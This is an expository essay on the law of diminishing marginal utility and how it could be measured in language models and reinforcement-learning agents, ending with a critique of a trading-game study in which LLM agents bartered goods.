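# Diminishing Marginal Utility in Artificial Agents: What Their Choices Show and How to Test It

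## What the law says and what choices can reveal about it

Marginal utility is the value to an agent of one more unit of a good, given what the agent already holds. Economists usually assume that this value falls as holdings rise, an assumption called the law of diminishing marginal utility. They framed it for people, whose hunger fades as they eat. Language models and reinforcement-learning agents now make choices over goods, points and money too, so we can ask whether the next unit is worth less to an agent that already has many. The answer depends on what "worth" means, which economists were debating long before there were artificial agents to test.

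In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall illustrated the law with an imaginary man who would buy six pounds of tea a year at 50 pence a pound, seven at 40, eight at 33, and so on up to thirteen at 17. Each price is roughly what the last pound is worth to him, so the sixth pound is worth about 50 pence and the thirteenth about 17, though the tea is the same. The total value of his tea still rises with every pound. Marshall assumed that the man's tastes stay the same as his stock of tea changes. Someone who hears a lot of good music and comes to want more of it is therefore no exception to the law, because his tastes have changed over time.

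### Where the law came from and what economists use it for

The idea first appeared in connection with gambling. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing, an average payoff of 10,000. Bernoulli thought that the poor man could sensibly sell it for 9,000 and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He concluded that the ticket's value to each man depends on what he already owns. He proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to existing wealth, so a gain dx at wealth x adds utility dy = b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Summing these gains from a starting fortune a gives y = b·log(x/a), a curve that keeps rising but flattens as wealth grows.

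With logarithmic utility, even a fair bet lowers a player's expected utility. A player with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a coin toss ends up with either 50 or 150, and this gamble is worth the same to the player as a certain √(50 × 150), or a little under 87 ducats. Taking the bet is therefore equivalent to losing about 13 ducats. For a player who starts with 200, the same bet is equivalent to losing about six.

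Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a Prussian civil servant, published a theory of pleasures in 1854 that almost nobody read. The HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen* translates his first law, under which a pleasure shrinks continuously as we satisfy it without interruption, until we reach satiety. Under his second law, a person without enough time for every pleasure does best to stop each one at the point where the last moment of each is equally good. William Stanley Jevons expressed the idea in calculus in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). If u is the total utility of a quantity x, the slope du/dx is its "final degree of utility", which later economists called marginal utility. This explained why people set no value on water although they would die without it. They have so much that another gallon adds almost nothing. Jevons claimed only that the slope "ultimately decreases", so it could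 rise at first.

Economic models use the law in several places, and Marshall's tea drinker illustrates two of them. He buys ten pounds of tea at 24 pence a pound and twelve at 19, so his demand curve slopes downward. Suppose instead that he has eighteen pounds of tea to last two years, and that the value of each year's tea adds up. Nine pounds a year is better for him than twelve and then six, because moving three pounds into the first year gains him 24 + 21 + 19 = 64 pence of value and loses him 28 + 33 + 40 = 101. Models of saving use the same reasoning to predict that people will spread consumption over time.

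Bernoulli himself applied the idea to insurance. A Petersburg merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles by sea. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so his average loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. If his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, he should buy the insurance when his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. An insurer with the same utility function and more than about 14,243 rubles should sell it to him, so both can gain from the same contract.

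Bernoulli also noticed an exception. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that gain more than a poorer man would. Bernoulli set such cases aside as very rare, but they deserve more attention with artificial agents, because any task with a target score puts the agent in the prisoner's position.

### What a ranking leaves open

Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, took up the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto's argument that choices of this kind cannot measure utility, even though Marshall's pence appear to do so. Choices show which of two bundles of goods a person prefers. With enough choices, an observer can rank all the bundles, but the ranking does not determine how much utility each one has. For example, five bundles with utilities of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 would be ranked the same way if their utilities were 1,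 4, 9, 16, 25 or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, so an observer could not use the person's choices to distinguish the three series.

Suppose an agent holds positive amounts x and y of two goods, and its utility is xy. Whether it has diminishing marginal utility depends on which formula an economist uses to represent its choices. Squaring and taking square roots both preserve the order of positive numbers, so xy, (xy)² and √(xy) rank every pair of bundles alike and predict the same choices. But the marginal utility of x is y under the first formula, which stays constant as x grows; 2xy² under the second, which rises; and ½√(y/x) under the third, which falls. With y fixed at 1 and x going from 1 to 4, utility is 1, 2, 3, 4 under xy; 1, 4, 9, 16 under (xy)²; and 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 under √(xy).

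In general, if we replace a utility u with f(u), where f is any increasing function, the rate at which the marginal utility of x changes becomes f′(u)·uₓₓ + f″(u)·uₓ², where uₓ is the original marginal utility of x and uₓₓ is the rate at which it changes. Because f″ can be positive or negative, this rate can change sign. The ratio of the marginal utilities of x and y doesn't change, because f′(u) cancels in f′(u)·uₓ / (f′(u)·uᵧ).

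That ratio is the marginal rate of substitution, the amount of y that would just make up for losing a small unit of x. It is y/x under all three formulas above, and riskless choices between goods can reveal it. The bundles (1, 12), (2, 6), (3, 4) and (4, 3) all have xy = 12, so the agent is indifferent among them. It gives up six units of y for its second unit of x, two for its third and one for its fourth. Textbooks call this a diminishing rate of substitution, though Hicks and Allen, who counted in the other direction, called it increasing.

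The rate falls from six to two to one along a line of equally good bundles, where every gain in x comes with a loss of y. Experimenters often give the agent more x and leave y unchanged, and the rate does not have to fall in that case. Pareto at first required it to, but Hicks and Allen point out that there are plenty of exceptions. For someone who lives on potatoes and begins to acquire meat, potatoes may lose value faster than meat does, and then he will offer more potatoes for the tenth cut of meat than he did for the fifth. This is possible because an agent's reservation price, the most it will give up for one more unit, is a ratio between two marginal values, and a change in either can move it.

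### Getting more than a ranking

One remedy is to hold one side of the ratio constant. Suppose that utility has the form v(x) + m, where m is money. The most the agent will pay for its next unit of x is then v(x + 1) − v(x), however much money it has. If that amount falls as x increases, then the marginal value of x, measured in money, is falling. Marshall similarly took the marginal utility of money as fixed for a given person at a given time, so long as the person's resources stay the same. He thought it varied between people and changed as a person grew richer. In his example, a clerk on £100 a year will walk to work through heavier rain than a clerk on £300 before paying for a ride. The marginal utility of money may therefore change during any test in which the agent's earnings accumulate.

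An experimenter can check part of the assumption by changing how much money the agent has and seeing whether its price for x stays the same. If it does, v(x) + m fits the choices. The constant value of money is still partly a convention, because squaring v(x) + m (where it is positive) preserves the ranking, as squaring xy did, but makes the value of an extra penny vary. The method can therefore measure the value of tea in pence, but not how much utility a penny adds.

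Risk offers another way in. William Vickrey (1945), in *Measuring Marginal Utility By Reactions To Risk*, judged that attempts to measure marginal utility from household budgets and demand curves had failed, and proposed studying how people respond to risk. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had supplied the theory a year earlier. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, sets out the conditions that such theories place on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

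- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: its comparisons do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if one lottery ranks between a better and a worse one, some mixture of the better and the worse is exactly as good as it.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into two others does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

An agent that meets all four chooses as if it were maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function U.

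This U is much more constrained than one that only ranks outcomes. Adding a constant to it or multiplying it by a positive number changes no choice, but squaring it can. If U = √x, a coin toss between 0 and 100 has an average utility of 5, so it is exactly as good as a sure 25 (its certainty equivalent). Squaring the function gives U = x, which makes the same toss as good as a sure 50. Offered the toss or a sure 30, the first agent would take the 30 and the second would take the toss.

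The continuity condition gives us a way to measure U. We can set U(0) = 0 and U(100) = 1, then find the chance of winning 100 that the agent considers exactly as good as a sure 50. If that chance is 70%, U(50) is 0.7, so the first fifty adds 0.7 and the second adds only 0.3. Economists call a curve with a falling slope concave. In this theory, concavity is the same thing as risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average.

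Philosophers disagree about whether U measures how much the agent values each unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) contrasts the view that a utility function corresponds to a real quantity, such as strength of desire, with the view that it is a convenient way to represent preferences. On the second view, a concave U describes how an agent chooses between gambles, and there is no further fact about U to discover. On either view, measuring U requires the agent's choices to satisfy the independence condition. If they don't, a researcher can still fit a curve to them, but the curve is not the U of the theory.

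### Three claims that share a name

"Diminishing marginal utility" can thus describe an agent's willingness to trade, its attitude to risk, or its reports. In trade, the agent gives up less of something else for each further unit of a good as it acquires more. Under risk, U is concave over amounts of the good. In reports, the agent states a lower value for each addition when asked to rate or price successive amounts.

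Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. An agent whose U is (xy)² has the ordinary diminishing rate of substitution, y/x, but it will take fair gambles on x because U gets steeper as x grows. An agent whose U is √(x + y) turns down every fair gamble, but its rate of substitution is constant, so it will always swap one unit of x for one of y, no matter how much of either it holds.

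Self-reports are less direct evidence of utility than choices are. Marshall held that economists can measure desires only indirectly, through what people will pay. *Measuring Utility*, Moscati's history of the subject, describes how the idea of direct measurement returned after 1970. Some behavioural economists hold that questionnaires can measure utility, understood as happiness or experience. Others think that preferences depend so heavily on how a researcher elicits them that there is nothing stable to measure. A language model's reports could differ even more from its choices. Its training text contains many statements of the law, and by imitating them it could produce ratings that fall neatly with each extra unit, whatever it would do when offered a trade.

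Satiation is easy to mistake for any of the three. It is a drop in the value of a good that follows recent receipt and fades with time. A man who has just eaten three loaves is satiated even if his cupboard is empty, while a hungry baker is not, even in a full shop. Early writers conflated satiation with the effect of holdings. Gossen's first law is about a pleasure enjoyed "without interruption", which is closer to satiation than to holdings, and Jevons moved between appetite and quantity possessed within a few lines. Marshall's version allows a clearer test because it refers to the stock a person already has. A test can separate the two effects by keeping the stock fixed and letting time pass. If the next unit recovers its value, the earlier fall was satiation.

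### What "utility" means for two kinds of agent

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, lists reward functions among the equivalents of utility functions in AI. The equivalence is loose, because the designer sets the reward function and the trained agent may not maximise it exactly. "Utility" can therefore mean either the reward used in training or the function that best represents the trained agent's choices. A test of the law should measure the second, using the first as a benchmark. If the designer awards one point per apple, every apple has the same marginal value under the reward function. If the agent's choices show a falling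 value, the cause must be something other than the reward function, perhaps the limits of the task (derived diminishing value) or a quirk of the training.

A language model is a network trained to predict text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. Researchers studying its choices usually describe a situation in a prompt, for example that it holds forty coins and somebody offers it another in exchange for some work, and record the reply. The forty coins exist only as words. The model receives no reward when it answers, although post-training may have rewarded similar answers, and no designer wrote a function over coins for it to maximise. So for a language model, "utility" can only mean a function that represents its choices across many prompts, if one exists. The same prompt can draw different replies on different runs, so researchers need the acceptance rate, the share of offers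 of a given kind that the model accepts, more than any single answer. If the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, or reverses its choice when the experimenter rewords the same offer, no single function will represent its choices.

Naudé argues that AI agents "more fully inhabit the world of neoclassical economics" than people do. This is plausible for a program with an explicitly specified objective. It is much less obvious for a language model, which learned from the writing of people who violate the axioms of rational choice, so the claim needs to be tested experimentally.

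Neither meaning of "utility" requires the agent to feel anything. Jevons built his theory on pleasure and pain, but on the representational view, saying that the tenth coin is worth less to an agent than the first is a claim about what the agent will give up, risk or report. Satiation doesn't require an appetite either, but it does require some record of the past. A reinforcement-learning agent can show satiation only if its memory or the state it observes carries information about what it has recently received. In a one-prompt experiment, a language model's only record of earlier receipts and elapsed time is what the experimenter writes in the prompt.

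## How an agent with linear utility behaves as its holdings grow

An agent has linear utility over points if its thousandth point is worth as much to it as its first. Its marginal utility for points does not diminish, but it may still give up less and less for each further unit of a good that helps it earn points. This agent is therefore the benchmark for any test of diminishing marginal utility: a decline in what an agent will give up for the next unit is evidence of diminishing utility only if it is faster than the linear agent's decline would be.

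### The acceptance rule and its noisy form

Suppose an agent holds n units of a good and somebody offers it one more at price p. Let v(n) be how much the agent values that extra unit, in the same currency as the price. An agent that makes no errors accepts if v(n) is greater than p and declines if v(n) is less than p, so v(n) is its reservation price. If the price stays at 4 while v(n) falls from 6 to 3, the agent goes from always accepting to never accepting.

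Actual choices are less tidy, so economists add a random error to the comparison. If the error follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one, the rule becomes

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(n) − p)/s)),

where s is the size of the noise. The agent accepts half of the offers priced at exactly v(n). When s is small, acceptance drops steeply as the price passes v(n), and when s is large it drops gently. The log odds of acceptance are simply (v(n) − p)/s.

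Park and Loomis, in *Comparing Models for Contingent Valuation Surveys*, fitted a model of this kind to 490 California deer hunters. The survey asked each hunter whether he would still have made his latest trip if it had cost a randomly chosen amount more. They estimated that the average trip was worth about $190 more than it cost, and that s was about $114.

In a language model, the noise comes from the way the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, then draws one at random, favouring those with higher scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this procedure is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which a person adds a random error to the value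 of each option and picks the one with the highest total. If the model must answer with a single token for "accept" or "decline", the log odds of acceptance are the "accept" logit minus the "decline" logit, divided by the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the noise disappears and the model always picks the option with the higher logit.

### Lower value or more noise

Suppose a researcher always charges a price of 4, and the agent's acceptance rate drops from 88% to 73% as its holdings grow. If v was 6 and s was 1 at the start, the drop could mean either that v has fallen to 5 or that s has risen to 2, with the other unchanged. In both cases (v − p)/s is 1, which gives 73%. Bierlaire states in *Derivation of the logit model* that a researcher can infer from choices only the product of the scale of the noise term and the preference weights, not the scale alone.

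Other prices separate the two explanations:

| Price | At the start (v = 6, s = 1) | Lower value (v = 5, s = 1) | More noise (v = 6, s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 8 | 12% | 5% | 27% |

A lower value reduces acceptance at every price. More noise pulls every rate towards 50%, so the agent takes fewer good offers and more bad ones. Acceptance rates at two prices are enough to calculate both the value v and the noise s. If the log odds of acceptance are L₁ at price p₁ and L₂ at price p₂, then s = (p₂ − p₁)/(L₁ − L₂) and v = p₁ + sL₁. Rates of 73% at a price of 4 and 27% at 6 correspond to log odds of about 1 and −1, so s is about 1 and v is 5. *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys* applied the same idea to recreational fishermen, separately estimating their valuations and the spread of their errors from the variation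 in the amounts offered.

A poor choice of prices can even reverse the apparent result. In *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) gave a large sample of Danes sets of choices in which random answers would make people look either more or less risk-averse. Depending on the set, people with higher cognitive ability appeared less risk-averse or more so, which suggests that ability was related to random choice and not to attitudes to risk. Similarly, if an agent's choices become noisier as its holdings grow, a researcher who offers it only bargains will see it accept fewer of them and conclude that it values additional units less. A researcher who offers only bad deals will see it accept more of them and conclude the opposite.

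Holding a language model's temperature constant does not guarantee a constant s, because the logits may respond more strongly to value under one prompt than another. Buchanan and Foster assume that the response is the same across prompts, but their tests of twelve models give some reason to doubt this. Adding a clearly inferior third asset to a choice between two could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original pair, even though its ranking was fairly stable. Strength of preference could also differ between a prompt that mentions forty coins and one that mentions four. The researcher therefore needs to test several prices at each level of holdings.

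In practice, what a model values can be separated from how consistently it chooses. Kireyev (2026), in *PriceBench*, had 28 language models choose between New York hotels. Models that chose consistently had large estimated weights on both price and quality, so they seemed to care more about both. Dividing the quality weight by the price weight removed this effect and gave the amount a model would pay for one more point of review score. At a nightly rate of $250, this amount ranged from $68 to $1,071 across twenty models, and its correlation with how consistently they chose was only −0.09. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View* (2026) found that valuations at a temperature of zero were broadly representative of those at 0.7, although some models' estimates varied much more between runs than others'.

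Some agents have no reservation price. Five of Kireyev's models picked the first hotel on the list 88% to 100% of the time, whatever the hotels were. A milder case would be a model that declines one offer in ten regardless of price, perhaps because it misreads the format. The formula has no term for such refusals, so if they become more common as holdings grow, they will look like a fall in value. Testers could detect them by including a few offers that any attentive agent would accept.

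Even with varied prices, a flatter curve may mean either that the agent is choosing more randomly or that the currency of the price matters less to it. In the second case, the gap between v(n) and p shrinks relative to the noise. If money loses half its value to the agent and nothing else changes, s doubles when measured in money. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that choice data cannot separate differences in noise between people from other reasons for their preference weights to rise and fall together. In one such case, Park and Loomis found that members of hunting clubs responded less to price than other hunters did, and interpreted the difference as one in the marginal utility of income. Their coefficients imply an s of roughly $143 for members and $100 for the others. A money price cannot show whether money itself has lost value, as with Marshall's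 pence, so testing for that requires a price in something else, such as effort.

### Why the best attainable score flattens

The rule so far takes v(n) as given. For an agent that wants points, v(n) depends on what it can do with the good, and under common conditions this makes v(n) fall. The standard model is a linear programme. The agent divides its resources among activities, each unit of an activity earns a fixed number of points and uses a fixed amount of each resource, and the agent cannot use more than it has. Let V(b) be the best score attainable with resources b. V is concave in b, and the proof takes four steps:

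1. Take two stocks of resources, b and b′, and the best plan for each. The plans earn V(b) and V(b′).
2. Mix the plans by carrying out a fraction θ of the plan for b and a fraction 1 − θ of the plan for b′. The mixture uses at most θb + (1 − θ)b′, so it is feasible with that stock.
3. Since points add up linearly, the mixture earns θV(b) + (1 − θ)V(b′).
4. The best plan for the mixed stock earns at least as much as this particular one, so V(θb + (1 − θ)b′) ≥ θV(b) + (1 − θ)V(b′).

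For one resource, let the two stocks be n − 1 and n + 1 units and take half of each plan. The inequality becomes V(n) ≥ ½V(n − 1) + ½V(n + 1), which rearranges to V(n) − V(n − 1) ≥ V(n + 1) − V(n). Each additional unit is therefore worth no more than the one before it, even if the agent values every point equally.

For example, suppose three jobs each need 10 hours of computing and pay 9, 5 and 2 points, and that part of a job earns part of its pay. The agent should start with the best-paid job and work down:

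| Hours already held | Best score at the end of the range | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 20 | 14 | 0.5 |
| 20 to 30 | 16 | 0.2 |
| More than 30 | 16 | 0 |

If each hour takes 0.4 points to buy, an agent without noise in its choices buys 20 hours and stops. With noise (s = 0.1), the agent accepts about 99% of offers in the first range, 73% in the second, 12% in the third and 2% after that. A researcher who saw only these rates might conclude that the agent was losing interest in points.

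Economists call the value of one more unit of a resource its shadow price. *Duality in Linear Programming* (McCarl and Spreen, 2020) describes it as an imputed value, which fits the example because an hour of computing earns nothing until the agent uses it for a job. *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (Koopmans, 1975) traces the idea to the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich, who showed in 1939 that an optimal production plan comes with such a price for every resource. Any resource that the plan does not use up has a shadow price of zero, like the thirty-first hour.

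The steps can be less obvious when several resources run short. Van Roy and Mason, in *Duality*, consider a factory that makes cars and trucks, with limits on metal stamping, engine assembly and the assembly of each vehicle. At present, another percentage point of stamping capacity adds about $0.68 million of profit. Their figures also give the value of a point at other stamping capacities, with the other limits unchanged. A factory with almost no stamping capacity would use it for trucks, which earn the most per unit of stamping, and each point would be worth $0.87 million. Once truck assembly was full, extra stamping would go to cars, at $0.75 million a point. Once engine assembly was full too, the factory could gain only by replacing trucks with cars, at $0.68 million a point. At about 105.5% of present stamping capacity, car assembly would also be full, and further stamping would be worth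 nothing. The value of a point falls at each step even though the owner values every dollar of profit equally.

Costs can rise for the same reason. *Lecture 3* (2026), from a course at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, uses the averaging argument to prove that the least cost of meeting a set of requirements is convex, so each further unit required adds at least as much cost as the one before. In its example, a student must prepare 9 units of coursework and also make progress on research. The coursework yields some research progress, so the first 4.5 units of research add no strain. Each further unit adds 2 units of strain, rising to 2.5 beyond 18 units. A worker in this position would turn down more offers at a fixed wage as its commitments grew, even if the value it placed on each unit of pay and each unit of strain never changed.

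At exactly 10 hours, the next hour is worth 0.5 but the last one was worth 0.9, so the agent should buy only below 0.5 and sell only above 0.9. This gap comes from what the jobs pay, though it resembles the endowment effect, a tendency to overvalue what one already owns. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* points out that a shadow price is the most an agent should pay on top of any costs already included in the payoffs. If the 9 points are what remains of 11 after a regular charge of 0.2 for each hour, the agent can sensibly pay up to 1.1 for an hour in total.

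The proof also assumes that the agent can scale its activities down. If each job earned points only on completion, the first nine hours would be worth nothing and the tenth would be worth 9 points. An agent with nine hours would then value another hour far more than an agent with none would, much like Bernoulli's prisoner just short of his ransom. Koopmans treats increasing returns, where larger-scale production is more productive, as the great exception to the linear theory. For example, if one job needs 20 hours and earns 30 points, while a smaller one needs 10 hours and earns 9, the first ten hours add 9 points and the next ten add 21.

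### Other causes of the same pattern

Some goods are useful only together. If an agent earns a point for each working torch, each torch takes one battery, and the agent has three torches and no batteries, it will value the first three batteries at a point each and a fourth at nothing. If it has four torches, it will value the fourth battery at a full point too. An experiment that increases the supply of one such good but not the other is therefore designed in a way that makes the good's marginal value fall.

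Storage limits have a more abrupt effect. If an agent has room for ten units, the eleventh is worthless. Even an agent that values points linearly can become selective before its store is full, if it expects better offers later. Suppose it is offered an item worth 5 points, and one more offer will follow, worth either 2 or 10 points with equal chances. Accepting an item fills one place and has no other effect. With two empty places, the agent should accept the first item, because it can take the next one as well. With only one, it should decline, because waiting for the next item is worth 6 points on average.

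A deadline can produce the pattern even without a limit on holdings. Suppose that in a ten-round game, a machine earns one point in every round after the agent buys it. A machine bought in round 1 earns 9 points, one bought in round 2 earns 8, and one bought in round 10 earns none. If the agent buys one machine per round, the value of the next machine falls by one point each time its holdings grow, but only because fewer rounds remain. An agent that started round 8 with no machines would value its first at only 2 points. Varying the initial stock and the number of rounds remaining independently would show which one causes the decline.

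An agent with linear utility can also value a second promise from a trading partner less than the first if it doubts that the partner will pay the larger debt. Suppose the agent assigns a 90% probability to being paid when a partner owes it 10 points, but when the partner owes it 20, it assigns a 70% probability to being paid in full and a 30% probability to getting nothing. One promise is then worth 9 points on average and two are worth 14, so the second adds only 5. If the points were paid at once instead, the second 10 would add as much as the first. A language model may discount promises in this way even when the prompt never mentions default, because its training text contains many examples of partners who do not pay.

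### Derived and intrinsic diminishing value

These are all cases of derived diminishing value, in which a good's marginal value falls because of the task's payoffs or limits, even for an agent that values its final score linearly. A game creates this directly if it awards fewer points for each additional unit of a good. Diminishing utility is intrinsic if marginal value still falls after accounting for the task's payoffs and limits. Koopmans's model of economic growth separates the two by using one curve for the output that a stock of capital can produce and another for the utility of consumption. Both curves flatten in his model, but either could be straight while the other flattened.

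The same separation works for a single agent. Let V(n) be the best score it can attain with n units and u(V) the value it places on that score. A small addition to its holdings is worth u′(V)·V′(n), and this value changes with n at the rate

u′(V)·V″(n) + u″(V)·V′(n)².

The V″ term is the derived part, and it is zero wherever the score rises in a straight line. The u″ term is the intrinsic part, and it is zero if the agent values its score linearly. In the computing example, the score rises in a straight line for the first ten hours, so an agent with linear utility should value the tenth hour exactly as much as the first.

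To detect a bend in u, a test must ask the agent to give up something other than points. An agent that gives up p points for another hour compares u(V(n + 1) − p) with u(V(n)), so it should accept if V(n + 1) − V(n) exceeds p, whatever the shape of u, as long as u is increasing. Suppose that u is the square root and each hour adds 0.9 points. The agent will give up to 0.9 points for either the first or the tenth hour. But if it gives effort instead, and each unit of effort subtracts a fixed amount of utility, the first hour is worth √0.9 − √0, or about 0.95, while the tenth is worth √9 − √8.1, or about 0.15. The most effort it will give for an hour falls by about five-sixths, whereas an agent with linear utility would show no change.

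The researcher can therefore check whether the reservation price still falls when the task no longer makes each extra hour worth less. If the researcher supplies an endless stream of 9-point jobs, every hour adds 0.9 points, and an agent with linear utility should give up as much effort for its thirty-first hour as for its first. An hour can also lose value with no change in holdings. When the agent holds five hours and the researcher withdraws the 9-point job, the value of the next hour drops from 0.9 to 0.5 points. If the reservation price still falls with endless jobs, and time, storage, trust and expected offers are also constant, the agent may have intrinsic diminishing utility. The fall could still be an artefact if the agent has misunderstood the task, for instance by assuming that the jobs will run out, or if the fall disappears when the researcher rewords the offer.

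## Trading games in which agents accumulate goods

The clearest report of a language model showing diminishing marginal utility comes from *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), in which Wang, Zhang and Chen had three agents running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet barter three goods. The agents accepted 70% of offers of a good when it was scarce and 23% when it was abundant. Wang and colleagues wrote that this pattern "mirrors the law of diminishing marginal utility in human economic behavior". But the game awards fewer points for another unit of a plentiful good, so an agent whose utility is linear in points would also turn such offers down.

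### How the game worked

The sociologist George Homans proposed in 1958 that people's dealings with one another are a form of exchange. Wang and colleagues set out to test six propositions from his theory on language models. One is the deprivation–satiation proposition, under which a reward loses value for someone who has received it often recently.

Each agent starts with 5 units of each of the goods A, B and C. At the start of every round it receives 15 more units of one good, its speciality, and it can get more of the other two only by trading. A round opens with up to three turns of negotiation, in which agents propose swaps and accept or reject them. Then all three agents decide at the same time how much to hand over. Promises are not binding, so an agent can accept a swap and deliver nothing. A set of three different goods is worth 9 points, a pair of different goods 4, and a single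 unit 1. The agents' goal is to maximise the total value of what they hold.

Between rounds, each agent updates a written account of its beliefs, desires and intentions, along with a score from 1 to 5 for its feelings towards each partner. Wang and colleagues ran the ten-round game five times, at about $35 a run.

Abundance here is an agent's stock of a good divided by the agent's average stock across all three goods in that round. When these ratios were sorted into four groups, acceptance fell steadily from the scarcest group to the most abundant.

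### What the scoring rule predicts

Let an agent hold x, y and z units of the three goods, sorted so that x ≤ y ≤ z. It can make x sets of three. The leftovers make y − x pairs, and z − y single units remain. The score is therefore

9x + 4(y − x) + (z − y) = 5x + 3y + z.

No other grouping scores higher. For instance, regrouping a set of three and a spare unit into two pairs lowers the score from 10 points to 8. The formula reproduces two totals that Wang and colleagues give. Holdings of 10, 15 and 20 score 50 + 45 + 20 = 115, and holdings of 7, 7 and 17 score 35 + 21 + 17 = 73.

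An agent with 5, 10 and 20 units of three goods has 75 points. One more unit of the scarcest good turns a pair into a set of three, which adds 5 points. One more of the middle good turns a single into a pair, which adds 3, and one more of the most plentiful good adds a single, worth 1. The score is concave in the holdings, like the best score in any linear programme, and these differences are a case of derived diminishing value.

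At these holdings, a linear agent gains 4 points by trading one unit of its most plentiful good for one of its scarcest, and loses 4 by doing the reverse. It would need at least six units of the plentiful good to give up one scarce unit. If every offer were one for one and the agent made no errors, it would accept every offer of its scarcest good and none of its most plentiful. The observed acceptance rate fell less sharply, from 70% to 23%.

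Adding some noise to the agent's choices closes most of the gap. Suppose the agent must give up goods worth 3.4 points for each unit on offer, and the size of the noise, s, is 2 points. The logistic rule then gives acceptance rates of 69% for a unit worth 5 points, 45% for one worth 3 and 23% for one worth 1. I chose the 3.4 and the 2 to fit, and two free parameters can always match two rates, so this does not establish that the agents were linear, but it does mean that the two rates are not evidence against linearity.

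### Abundance is not the same as holdings

The measure of abundance causes a further difficulty. It depends on an agent's stock of a good relative to its other goods, whereas the law is about the stock of the good itself. An agent with ten units of A can value the next one at 5, 3 or 1 points, depending on what else it has:

| Units of A | Units of the other two goods | A relative to the average stock | Points from one more A |
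|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 and 20 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 10 | 5 and 20 | 0.86 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 and 5 | 1.76 | 1 |

The agent holds the same amount of A in every row, but A becomes more "abundant" and loses value because the agent has less of everything else. The measure also misses some growth that it should detect. If an agent's holdings double from 5, 10 and 20 to 10, 20 and 40, all three ratios stay the same. An agent that wanted each good less as its stock of that good grew would behave differently after the doubling, but both situations would fall into the same one of Wang and colleagues' four groups.

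In some stretches of the game, each additional unit of a good adds the same number of points. For an agent with 5 units of A and 20 each of B and C, each of the next fifteen units of A adds 5 points, while the twenty-first unit it holds would add only 1. A linear agent should therefore value the sixth unit as much as the twentieth, even though the ratio rises from 0.33 to nearly 1. If the agents became less willing to accept A within such a stretch, at the same price and from equally trusted partners, the scoring rule could not explain it. The records of the five runs may contain enough such offers to check this, though with three agents and ten rounds per run there cannot be many.

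Even that check would measure the agent's taste for the good, not for points. Both sides of a swap count towards the same score, so swaps with certain delivery cannot show whether the agent's utility for points is curved. Neither can hours of computing bought with points. Uncertain delivery helps slightly, because accepting a promise is then a gamble, and an agent with concave utility would be warier of large ones. But to interpret that wariness, a researcher would have to know how likely each agent thought its partner was to deliver.

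### Instructions in the prompts

The agents' instructions could also have produced this pattern without any valuation. The prompt for updating beliefs and plans lists "ABC Balance Priority" as the first of its core strategic anchors and includes an instruction to keep progressing towards the nine-point set. An agent that obeyed this would seek the goods it lacked and turn down those it had plenty of. Because the instruction is good advice under the scoring rule, it is hard to distinguish an agent that follows it from one that works out the value of each good.

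Another prompt governs whether the agent goes on negotiating. It instructs the agent to stop if any of several conditions holds. One is that the agent already has "sufficient resource combinations" for its goals, which is close to an instruction to be satiated. Oddly, another is that an offer still needs a response, so an agent that took the prompt literally would stop talking instead of answering. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they counted unanswered offers. If they counted them as refusals, some of the refusals came from this rule.

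Other findings in the same experiment also match the prompts closely. Wang and colleagues describe three phases of play, with cautious small trades at first, larger exchanges in the middle and more broken promises near the end. In the prompts, they recommend small trades early and complementary exchanges in the middle, and mention that betrayal is more common near the end. They also instructed the agents to reduce trade with unreliable partners and to stop dealing with those who failed repeatedly. The agents cut their later exchanges with a partner by about 33% after a minor breach of promise, 65% after a moderate one and 97% after a severe one. Because so much of the agents' behaviour matches their prompts, I would want to see the 70% and 23% replicated without the balance priority and the stopping rule before attributing them to the model. A standard way to test this is to change the wording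 of the prompts while keeping the payoffs the same.

### Which offers the agents received

Wang and colleagues did not randomly assign which goods were abundant. An agent's most plentiful good is usually its speciality, which it receives every round whether it trades or not. Its partners can get that good only from the agent or from each other, so a partner who offers it is, unusually, trying to trade back what the agent has been selling. Such offers may have come at worse prices than offers of scarce goods, and the acceptance rates are not adjusted for price. A low acceptance rate for abundant goods could therefore reflect bad offers as well as the goods' low value to the agent.

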